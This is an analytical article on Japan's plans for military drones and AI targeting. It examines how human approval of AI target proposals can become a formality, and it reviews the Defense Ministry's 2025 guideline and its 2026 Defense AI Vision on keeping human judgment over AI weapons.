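That concern also explains a confusing phrase about a second project, the "AI orchestrator". This platform would use several AI models and assign each task to a suitable one based on the task's difficulty and secrecy. ABC News' *Japan to beef up its defense with drones, AI and missiles* (2026) described the ministry as "ensuring its autonomous selection and operation", which sounds like software that runs itself. The Japanese text uses 主権性 (*shukensei*), or sovereignty. The ministry wants Japan to keep control of the AI it uses, and it applies the same word to its planned cloud service for secret data.

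The confusion is understandable because elsewhere in the same request the ministry uses 自律性 (*jiritsusei*), the ordinary word for autonomy, to mean Japan's economic self-reliance. It uses a related form for the companion aircraft that is to judge by itself. The orchestrator could still supply models for target selection, but its description includes no authority to attack.

### How approval can become a formality

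The Defense Ministry wrote in its July 2024 basic policy on AI, *防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針*, that AI only supports human judgment. Whether this is true in practice depends heavily on speed.

Suppose an invasion fleet is approaching and the software proposes 60 targets an hour to one officer. For each one, the officer should look at the original image, check for civilian vessels nearby and confirm that the target has not moved. If this takes five minutes, the officer can check 12 targets an hour while the other 48 keep approaching. The commander could let them approach, but that might lose the battle. The commander could also assign four more officers, but the SDF is short of them. The remaining option is to tell the one officer to work faster. Checking all 60 would leave one minute per target, which is time for little more than reading the software's label and agreeing.

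Good software makes the problem worse in one respect. If 95 percent of its proposals are right, the officer will learn that careful checking nearly always wastes time, but at 60 proposals an hour, three will still be wrong. The officer also sees only what the software puts on the screen. If the software has labeled a ferry as a landing ship and left out the radio signal that identified it as a ferry, a second look at the screen will not help much.

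Some people in Japan's defense establishment have noticed parts of this problem. Vice Admiral Hiroyuki Habuchi, head of the navy's staff college, gave his personal view in the presentation *新技術が軍事活動に与える影響*, which listed overreliance on AI among the challenges. Eiko Iwata of the ministry's research institute warned that AI can bring biases from its training data and an organization's existing habits into military decisions. In *ジェンダー視点から捉える軍事AIと意思決定・リーダーシップ* (2026), she asks who is in a position to object to an AI's recommendation. During a landing, a junior officer who rejects a proposal may have to justify the delay to a commander, and agreeing is much easier because the software has already supplied a reason.

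After studying the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, the Defense Ministry concluded that American forces were deciding faster because AI helped them select targets and means of attack. It said the SDF must not fall behind that pace, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026). The ministry plans to reflect this conclusion in the revised security documents.

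People who warn about AI targeting usually cite the war in Gaza. The think tank Japan Institute of International Affairs wrote in *人工知能・無人機の開発・拡散がもたらす安全保障への影響* (2024) that Israel was reportedly using AI to recognize targets and, in effect, to automate attacks. The institute expects more misidentified targets and civilian harm if other countries adopt similar systems. Japan would probably fight at sea, where warships are easier to tell from civilian vessels than fighters in a city are from civilians. The comparison with Gaza is more worrying for the small drones designed to attack people.

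Responsibility would also be harder to assign. OECD's *Japan Considers U.S. AI for Military Command, Raising Risk Concerns* (2026), another machine-written digest, lists accidental attacks and unclear responsibility among the concerns about the American software. If the software labeled a ferry as a target and an officer approved the strike, the officer could blame the label, the ministry could blame the officer, and the company could blame the ministry for using its product in Japanese waters. Each would be partly right, and Japan's pledge would not apply because a person approved the attack.

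The SDF could make human review a real check by limiting how many proposals each officer receives, requiring a second source of information for each target and tracking how often officers reject a proposal. An officer who has approved 2,000 proposals in a row is probably no longer checking them. All of these measures require more time or people, which the software is supposed to save.

### Recruits, cost and deterrence

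Supporters argue that Japan cannot find enough recruits and that drones offer a cheaper way to deter an attack. The shortage is not in serious dispute, but Grant Newsham, a retired US Marine colonel, told the newspaper Nikkei in June 2026 that the SDF should make service a well-paid and respected career instead of focusing on robots and AI. Better pay might well help, but it cannot enlarge Japan's shrinking population of young people, and Newsham also wants to double the size of the navy and air force, which would require many more recruits.

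Drones also need pilots and mechanics, and in its fiscal 2027 request the ministry plans to have outside contractors train those for its MQ-9Bs. Drones and targeting software reduce the need for staff most when one person can launch many drones that search for targets, or approve many proposed targets, but this is also when human control is weakest. Recruitment is therefore a strong argument for using drones in transport and surveillance, but for attack drones it is partly an argument for giving people less to do with each attack.

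Drones are cheaper as single weapons, and one that destroys a landing craft or makes a warship waste an expensive interceptor is good value. But the program as a whole would not be cheap, since the draft would multiply spending by six. Kyodo noted doubts about how a heavily indebted country would pay for the defense plan.

Japan would also have to replace the drones it lost, since weeks of heavy fighting could use up a stock that took five years to build. The draft's 50,000 aircraft come to about 10,000 a year, while Defense Minister Shinjiro Koizumi said in May that Russia and Ukraine were buying an estimated five to seven million drones annually. Japan does not need to match that number, because most of the small drones used on a long land front would be of little use to an island country.

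Masayuki Masuda of the ministry's research institute told Ryall (2026), in *Japan aims to catch up on drone warfare by tapping Ukraine's experience*, that he was optimistic Japan's many small companies could produce cheap drones quickly. The Defense Science and Technology Board, however, found that Japan's industrial base for mass production was weak, though the country was not fatally behind in basic drone technology. Experts told the Associated Press that fully domestic drones would be hard to develop because Chinese imports dominate Japan's commercial market.

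Reliance on Chinese parts is the most serious practical objection to the supporters' case. China is the country Japan most wants to deter, and it could stop exporting motors, batteries and other parts when a crisis began. The board recommends paying civilian manufacturers to expand their production lines and arranging supplies from allies. Both steps should make Japan safer, but parts from outside China will probably cost more, at least at first, so the drones may be less cheap, and being cheap is part of their appeal.

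Manabu Shimamoto of the Japan UAS Industrial Development Association, an industry group with an interest in larger orders, argues that drones "can make an enemy think twice before attacking". This is plausible for SHIELD, because an invasion fleet is vulnerable and cannot hide near a coast. Deterrence depends, however, on the enemy believing that Japan has enough drones and that they will work under jamming.

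Critics worry that a government will use force more readily when no crew is at risk. Japan's legal limits make this less of a danger than for a country that often fights abroad. But a clash over a remote island might begin with one side shooting down an unmanned aircraft, and leaders might treat that as a minor step until the other side answered with a crewed ship.

### The dispute over exclusive defense

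Attack drones can fit a policy of using force only after an attack. A drone that can only hit landing craft near a Japanese beach, for example, is clearly defensive. The 10,000 long-range drones in the draft are harder to classify, because the ministry plans to use attack drones together with long-range missiles for counterstrikes on targets such as bases in the attacker's own territory. Whether such a strike is defensive depends mostly on when it happens.

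On July 8, 2026, Mikishi Daimon, a Communist member of the upper house, cited reports that the SDF was considering Palantir's command software. He argued that it would bring the SDF into the American chain of command and that Japan might depart from exclusive defense and carry out a pre-emptive attack, according to *米指揮下「専守防衛」逸脱の危険* (2026) in the party newspaper Shimbun Akahata. His claim was about how Japan might come to use the software, and he did not argue that the policy legally exempts software. Buying an American program would not change Japanese law or give an American officer authority over Japanese troops.

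His concern is still reasonable in a narrower form. Software of this kind can estimate the enemy's intentions as well as find targets. Suppose it predicts, from shared American data, that missile launchers on the Chinese coast are about to fire on Japan. If the commander waits, the missiles may land, but if Japan strikes first and the forecast is wrong, Japan will have started the war. Japan's leaders would have to decide within minutes whether an attack had begun, relying mostly on a system whose reasoning they could not check in time. The ministry's wish to keep up with American decision-making would add to the pressure. A Japanese-built system would reduce dependence on American data and software, but it could make the same mistake.

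The Communist Party wants the government to abandon command-and-control AI for the SDF. Upper house member Taku Yamazoe made that demand on December 1, citing the ministry's new Defense AI Vision, and also demanded that the government lead the way to a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to the party's Tokyo committee in *自衛隊への指揮統制ＡＩ導入やめよ* (2026).

*Japan's reported target of 52,000 unmanned systems raises questions* (2026), published by People's Daily Online from the state-run Global Times, says Japan is becoming militarist and questions whether it can afford the plan. On CCTV, Wei called the drones and underwater vehicles provocative and said Japan's intention to use force abroad was growing. These outlets belong to the Chinese state, which is expanding its own military and whose forces the weapons are mainly meant to stop. Kyodo's reporting supports their doubts about money,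 but they offer little evidence of aggressive intent beyond the range and number of the weapons.

Japan still has to consider China's reaction, however self-serving it is. Naoaki Hidani of the Dentsu Soken Center for Economic Security Research told Kyodo that others may see something as provocative even if Japan does not. Chinese planners cannot tell whether 10,000 long-range drones are meant to answer an attack or start one. They may respond by buying more missiles or planning to destroy the drones early in a crisis. Short-range coastal drones carry much less of this risk because they cannot reach China.

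## What human control the ministry's rules require

Japan's main rules on human control over AI weapons are in the Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development of AI-Equipped Defense Systems*, issued on June 6, 2025. The SDF has worked on AI since the mid-2010s, but Ryo Hinata-Yamaguchi (2026) credits this guideline and the ministry's July 2024 basic policy on AI with setting the direction of that work. The ministry promised the guideline in the 2024 policy as a way to turn Japan's international commitments, including the pledge on fully autonomous weapons, into checks on individual projects.

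### How the ministry sorts projects

The ministry first asks whether the AI's output affects a destructive function of the system the equipment belongs to. If it does not, the project is "low-risk", and the office running it does most of the assessment itself. If it does, the project needs a legal and policy review before it can start. The ministry cancels projects that fail this review and classes those that pass as "high-risk", which go through a technical review at several points in their development.

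Some press accounts define high-risk weapons differently from the guideline. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Announces First 'AI Weapons Guidelines'*, which cites two Japanese newspapers, high-risk weapons are those whose AI can identify a target and attack it immediately, while low-risk weapons involve human judgment in the attack. By that account, a drone that picks out a target with AI but needs an operator's permission to attack would not need either review. Under the guideline it should get both, because its AI picks out the target and the guideline makes no exception for human approval. The ministry's summary slides, *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), use the same test as the guideline.

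This test also covers weapons that are not aimed at people. One project in the slides is a group of unmanned ground vehicles whose tasks include destroying enemy unmanned vehicles. If AI helps aim their weapons, the project should go to review. But the requirement for human involvement applies only to weapons with "lethal force", so reviewers might accept less human judgment in a weapon built only to destroy machines.

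### The legal and policy review

Reviewers examine the weapon's planned functions and intended uses while it is still a concept. They apply two requirements, which the ministry calls A-1 and A-2.

A-1 requires compliance with international and domestic law. The weapon must not cause unnecessary suffering, and its concept must provide for attacking only military targets. The concept must also include ways to prevent attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The SDF must be able to take precautions from the choice of target until the attack. These duties apply to every weapon, with or without AI.

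A-2 is Japan's pledge on autonomous weapons, which the ministry has turned into two questions for reviewers:

- Does the concept allow "an appropriate level of human judgment to intervene", within a responsible chain of command?
- Is the project something other than a lethal autonomous weapon that operates completely without human involvement?

The May 2024 working paper did not make clear whether Japan would reject a weapon that had some human involvement but too little human judgment. The guideline lists judgment as a separate question from involvement, so such a weapon should fail. A reviewer who wanted to approve it could argue that both questions come under a heading that repeats the narrower pledge, and that the judgment question therefore only checks that there is some human involvement. That reading is weaker because it would make the judgment question almost redundant.

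The larger difficulty is that "appropriate" is vague. The ministry sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of weapons per operator. It also does not specify whether a person must exercise judgment at launch, during target selection or just before the strike. The word "allow" is loose too, since a drone could have a confirmation step that its operator can switch off and still "allow" human judgment. Reviewers should ask about such a setting because they examine intended uses, but the guideline has no rule on it.

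### The technical review

Technical reviewers examine a high-risk project before it starts, before the ministry approves the design, before testing and before the equipment enters use. They are ministry staff with expertise in AI, and they check seven requirements.

| Requirement | What reviewers check |
|---|---|
| B-1: Human responsibility | Whether the operator can step in at the right time and to the right degree, and who is responsible for what |
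| B-2: Operator's understanding | Whether operators can learn how the system behaves, and what prevents them from relying on it too much |
| B-3: Fairness | Whether bias in the data and the model stays within an acceptable level |
| B-4: Transparency | Whether others can later verify the data, methods and algorithms, and who is accountable |
| B-5: Reliability | Whether tests use several measures and data that resemble real operations |
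| B-6: Safety | Whether a mechanism reduces the risk of malfunctions and serious accidents |
| B-7: Law | Whether there are measures to prevent breaches of the law during use |

B-1 matters most for human control, but it does not expressly require that an operator be able to call off an attack. The US-led political declaration on military AI, which Japan joined in 2023, more concretely calls for safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The ministry reprints this passage in the guideline but does not make it a question for reviewers.

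B-2 deals with the danger that officers will approve the software's proposals without really checking them. In an appendix, the ministry suggests tools from the US Department of Defense, including a nine-question survey that measures how much people trust a system. The survey might identify an operator who trusts the software too much, but an operator could give sensible answers in an office and still approve a target every minute during a landing. A better test would be to insert false targets in an exercise and count how many the operators reject. The appendix lists tools for B-2 through B-6 but none for B-1, so reviewers have no suggested way to measure human control itself.

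Testing reliability will also be hard. In the 2024 basic policy, the ministry acknowledged that military data is scarce compared with civilian data and that AI performs worse in situations without precedent. An invasion of Japan would be such a situation. The ministry suggested collecting data through exercises, which should help, although an exercise cannot fully reproduce an enemy trying to fool the software.

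### Three imagined drones

Suppose the ministry develops an unarmed surveillance drone whose AI labels ships as "landing ship", "ferry" or "fishing boat". If the labels go only to analysts studying shipping traffic, the project is low-risk, and the project office itself checks the seven technical requirements at progress meetings.

If the labels also go to a missile battery, whether the guideline covers the drone depends on what counts as the "system". The drone has no destructive function by itself, but the coastal defense network it belongs to has many. The guideline does not define where a system ends. The wider definition makes more sense, because if the software labels a ferry as a landing ship, the people aboard are in the same danger whether the drone or the battery carries the missile. But the wider definition would also bring many more projects into review, which gives a busy ministry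 a reason to prefer the narrower one.

If the drone carries a warhead and attacks only after an operator confirms the target, the project clearly needs a legal and policy review. It should meet A-2 fairly easily, since a person decides on every attack. Whether the confirmation is a real check falls mainly under B-1 and B-2. Reviewers could reject a design that gave the operator five seconds to decide, but the text doesn't require them to.

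The hardest case is a drone that searches for and picks its own targets after launch. A commander might limit it to attacking landing craft in a small bay for 30 minutes, but the guideline does not specify whether setting those limits amounts to an appropriate level of judgment under A-2.

A-1 may be the greater obstacle. Software may recognize the shape of a landing craft, but someone would have to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage before launch. That assessment would be outdated if a ferry carrying evacuees entered the bay ten minutes later. Restricting the drone to a small area and a short time reduces this risk, while a drone that searches for hours along a busy coast would be much harder to justify. Reviewers could therefore reasonably approve the drone with tight limits and reject it without them. The guideline sets no such limits, so reviewers would have to set them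 for each project.

### What the guideline leaves out

The guideline covers equipment from the concept stage to the end of research and development, and it is mainly for projects that build prototypes. Only machine learning counts as AI under the guideline. In its 2024 policy, the ministry explained that machine learning brings problems, such as biased training data, that older software working from human-written rules did not have. But a weapon can choose its own targets without machine learning. For example, a drone could follow simple written instructions to dive at any radar transmitting on certain frequencies. The guideline's reviews would not apply to such a drone, although it must still comply with the law and Japan's pledge is not limited to machine learning.

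The ministry handles projects that had already begun by June 2025 case by case, depending on how far they have progressed. This is a large exception. The slides give four examples of AI projects: a combat-support surface vessel (fiscal 2024 to 2030), AI for unmanned aircraft (fiscal 2022 to 2027), the ground vehicles (fiscal 2025 to 2027) and a long-endurance underwater vehicle (fiscal 2019 to 2024). Three of the four started before fiscal 2025, and the underwater project was due to end before the guideline existed.

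The companion aircraft for Japan's next fighter is new enough that the full procedure applies to it. But if the ministry decides that the aircraft's decoy and electronic-warfare functions are not destructive, the project would count as low-risk, even though the aircraft might later carry missiles. The guideline does not specify what kind of change requires the ministry to reclassify a project.

The ministry can also change A-2, which it describes as Japan's "current policy stance". It will consider revising it if international discussions produce ideas that Japan wants to adopt. The talks in Geneva could lead to a stricter requirement, but a revision could also weaken it. A-1 is harder to change because the ministry cannot rewrite the law by itself.

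The guideline's reviews do not cover drones that the ministry buys ready-made, but the ministry states in the guideline that it will not introduce equipment whose use the law forbids. In its 2024 policy, it also wrote that it must confirm the legality of AI equipment both when developing it and when introducing it, and that people must stay involved when the SDF uses AI. For "responsible use" during purchase and operation, however, the ministry promised only to keep studying possible measures.

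A drone from a foreign manufacturer would therefore have to be lawful and leave people some role, but neither document sets out an equivalent of the A-2 questions or the four technical checks for such a purchase. This gap could matter more than any of the others, because Japan wants large numbers of attack drones and buying existing models is the quickest way to get them. The ministry could close much of the gap by asking sellers the same questions before signing a contract.

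### The Defense AI Vision

On November 27, 2026, the ministry published the Defense AI Vision, which revises the 2024 policy. The first of its five principles is that judgment and responsibility rest with humans, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」* (2026).

The biggest change is that the ministry wants people to set an AI's purpose and the limits of its authority, supervise it according to its use and risk, and intervene when necessary, rather than only check what it produces. The ministry expects to use more "AI agents", programs that carry out a series of tasks with authority people have given them, as well as AI in robots.

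| Subject | Basic policy, July 2024 | Defense AI Vision, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | AI supports human judgment, and "human involvement must be ensured" | AI supports human judgment, and humans "bear ultimate command and responsibility" |
| Method of control | Consider bringing in human judgment at suitable moments | Set purpose and authority, supervise by risk, intervene when necessary |
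| Overreliance | Take measures against it | Train users and supervisors to compare AI proposals with other information |
| Checks during use | Continue evaluating and improving the AI | Monitor it, reassess it regularly and go back to an earlier version if necessary |
| Fully autonomous lethal weapons | No intention to develop them | No intention to develop them |

A Kyodo report published in The Straits Times, *Japan Defence Ministry's new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026), described the sentence about ultimate command and responsibility as "strengthening language on human oversight". The rest of the Vision partly supports this reading. The ministry tells its personnel not to accept AI proposals blindly, and wants them to be able to see, where possible, what information a proposal is based on and how certain it is. The ministry also wrote that it was not aiming for a command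 system in which AI makes the judgments.

The journalist Hiroaki Kojima, in *防衛省はなぜAI活用を急ぐのか* (2026), emphasizes a different change, from a 2024 policy he calls somewhat restrained to a Vision he sees as a step toward using AI actively in Japan's defense. He does not argue that the Vision weakens human control. He also wonders whether the ministry wrote the Vision with a tighter budget in mind, since Kyodo had reported that the government was moving to hold defense spending over the next five years to just under ¥60 trillion, well below the ministry's estimate.

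The text can also be read as requiring less human control. A commander can bear "ultimate" responsibility for a searching drone without seeing any of its targets. If people set an AI's purpose and authority in advance and intervene only when necessary, they may make fewer decisions about individual attacks than if they checked every output. But the ministry also wrote that humans are to make decisions themselves. This rules out the searching drone if it includes each decision to attack, though the drone could still be acceptable if it means only the decision to launch.

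The Vision is stricter about who answers for a mistake and about monitoring AI after its introduction, but it is probably looser, or at least more flexible, about how often a person must decide. This flexibility is not always bad, since a firm limit on where a drone may attack could protect a ferry better than an exhausted officer who approves everything on the screen. But the commander must know what will be in the area for a limit set in advance to work, and supervision requires a working communications link. The ministry plans to consider other ways for unmanned equipment to continue a mission when communications fail. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's account does not specify whether a weapon could go on attacking then.

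The ministry has left the details to an action plan. Nihon Jiji Shimbun notes that this plan and the ministry's priority projects will determine which missions get human supervision and at what stage.

### Who reviews the projects and what they can see

The most obvious objection to the guideline is that the ministry reviews itself. The Japan Times called ensuring objectivity and reliability a key challenge for this reason. The ministry wants new weapons, and an official who rejects one may delay equipment colleagues consider urgent.

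The ministry requires the legal and policy review to include legal experts and to take place at a meeting separate from the office that runs the project. Technical reviewers are to consult outside experts when they need to. These checks are useful, and secrecy is a fair reason to keep some reviewers inside the government. But the outside experts can only give opinions on technical matters, and only if the ministry asks. They are the only private-sector participants in the ministry's diagram of the reviews. The guideline gives outsiders no role in deciding whether human judgment is "appropriate", the question on which an independent view would be most valuable.

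The initial sorting of projects by risk is weaker still, because the guideline does not specify who decides whether a project is low-risk and leaves detailed procedures to separate rules. If the project office decides, it could take a narrow view of the system, classify it as low-risk to avoid both reviews, and then assess its own work.

Reviewers also depend on what companies disclose, and The Japan Times noted that the data can involve intellectual property. A company may regard its training data as its most valuable asset, but without it reviewers could hardly tell whether the software was trained on enough examples of ferries to recognize one at night. B-4 gives reviewers grounds to ask for this information, but the guideline does not expressly give them the power to demand it, so the ministry would need to require disclosure in its contracts.

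Supporters say clear rules will bring more companies into defense work. At a press conference on June 6, 2025, Gen Nakatani, then defense minister, said the guideline was meant to manage risk and to make research and development more predictable for businesses, which he expected to promote the use of AI in equipment. In its 2024 policy, the ministry had similarly hoped that predictability would make it easier to cooperate with companies and research institutions, and it described universities as research partners and advisers.

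This argument is reasonable. A company is more likely to invest if it knows at the start what would make the ministry cancel a project, and cancellation costs least at the concept stage. Universities could also supply some of the independent expertise needed for the reviews. But the two purposes can conflict, because a ministry trying to attract companies has a reason not to demand too much of their data or reject too many of their projects.

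Publishing results would help outsiders judge whether that is happening, but the guideline does not require the ministry to publish anything about its reviews. The ministry could release how many projects it has reviewed, changed and canceled without revealing how any weapon works. It could also describe, in general terms, any design it has rejected for leaving too little to human judgment.
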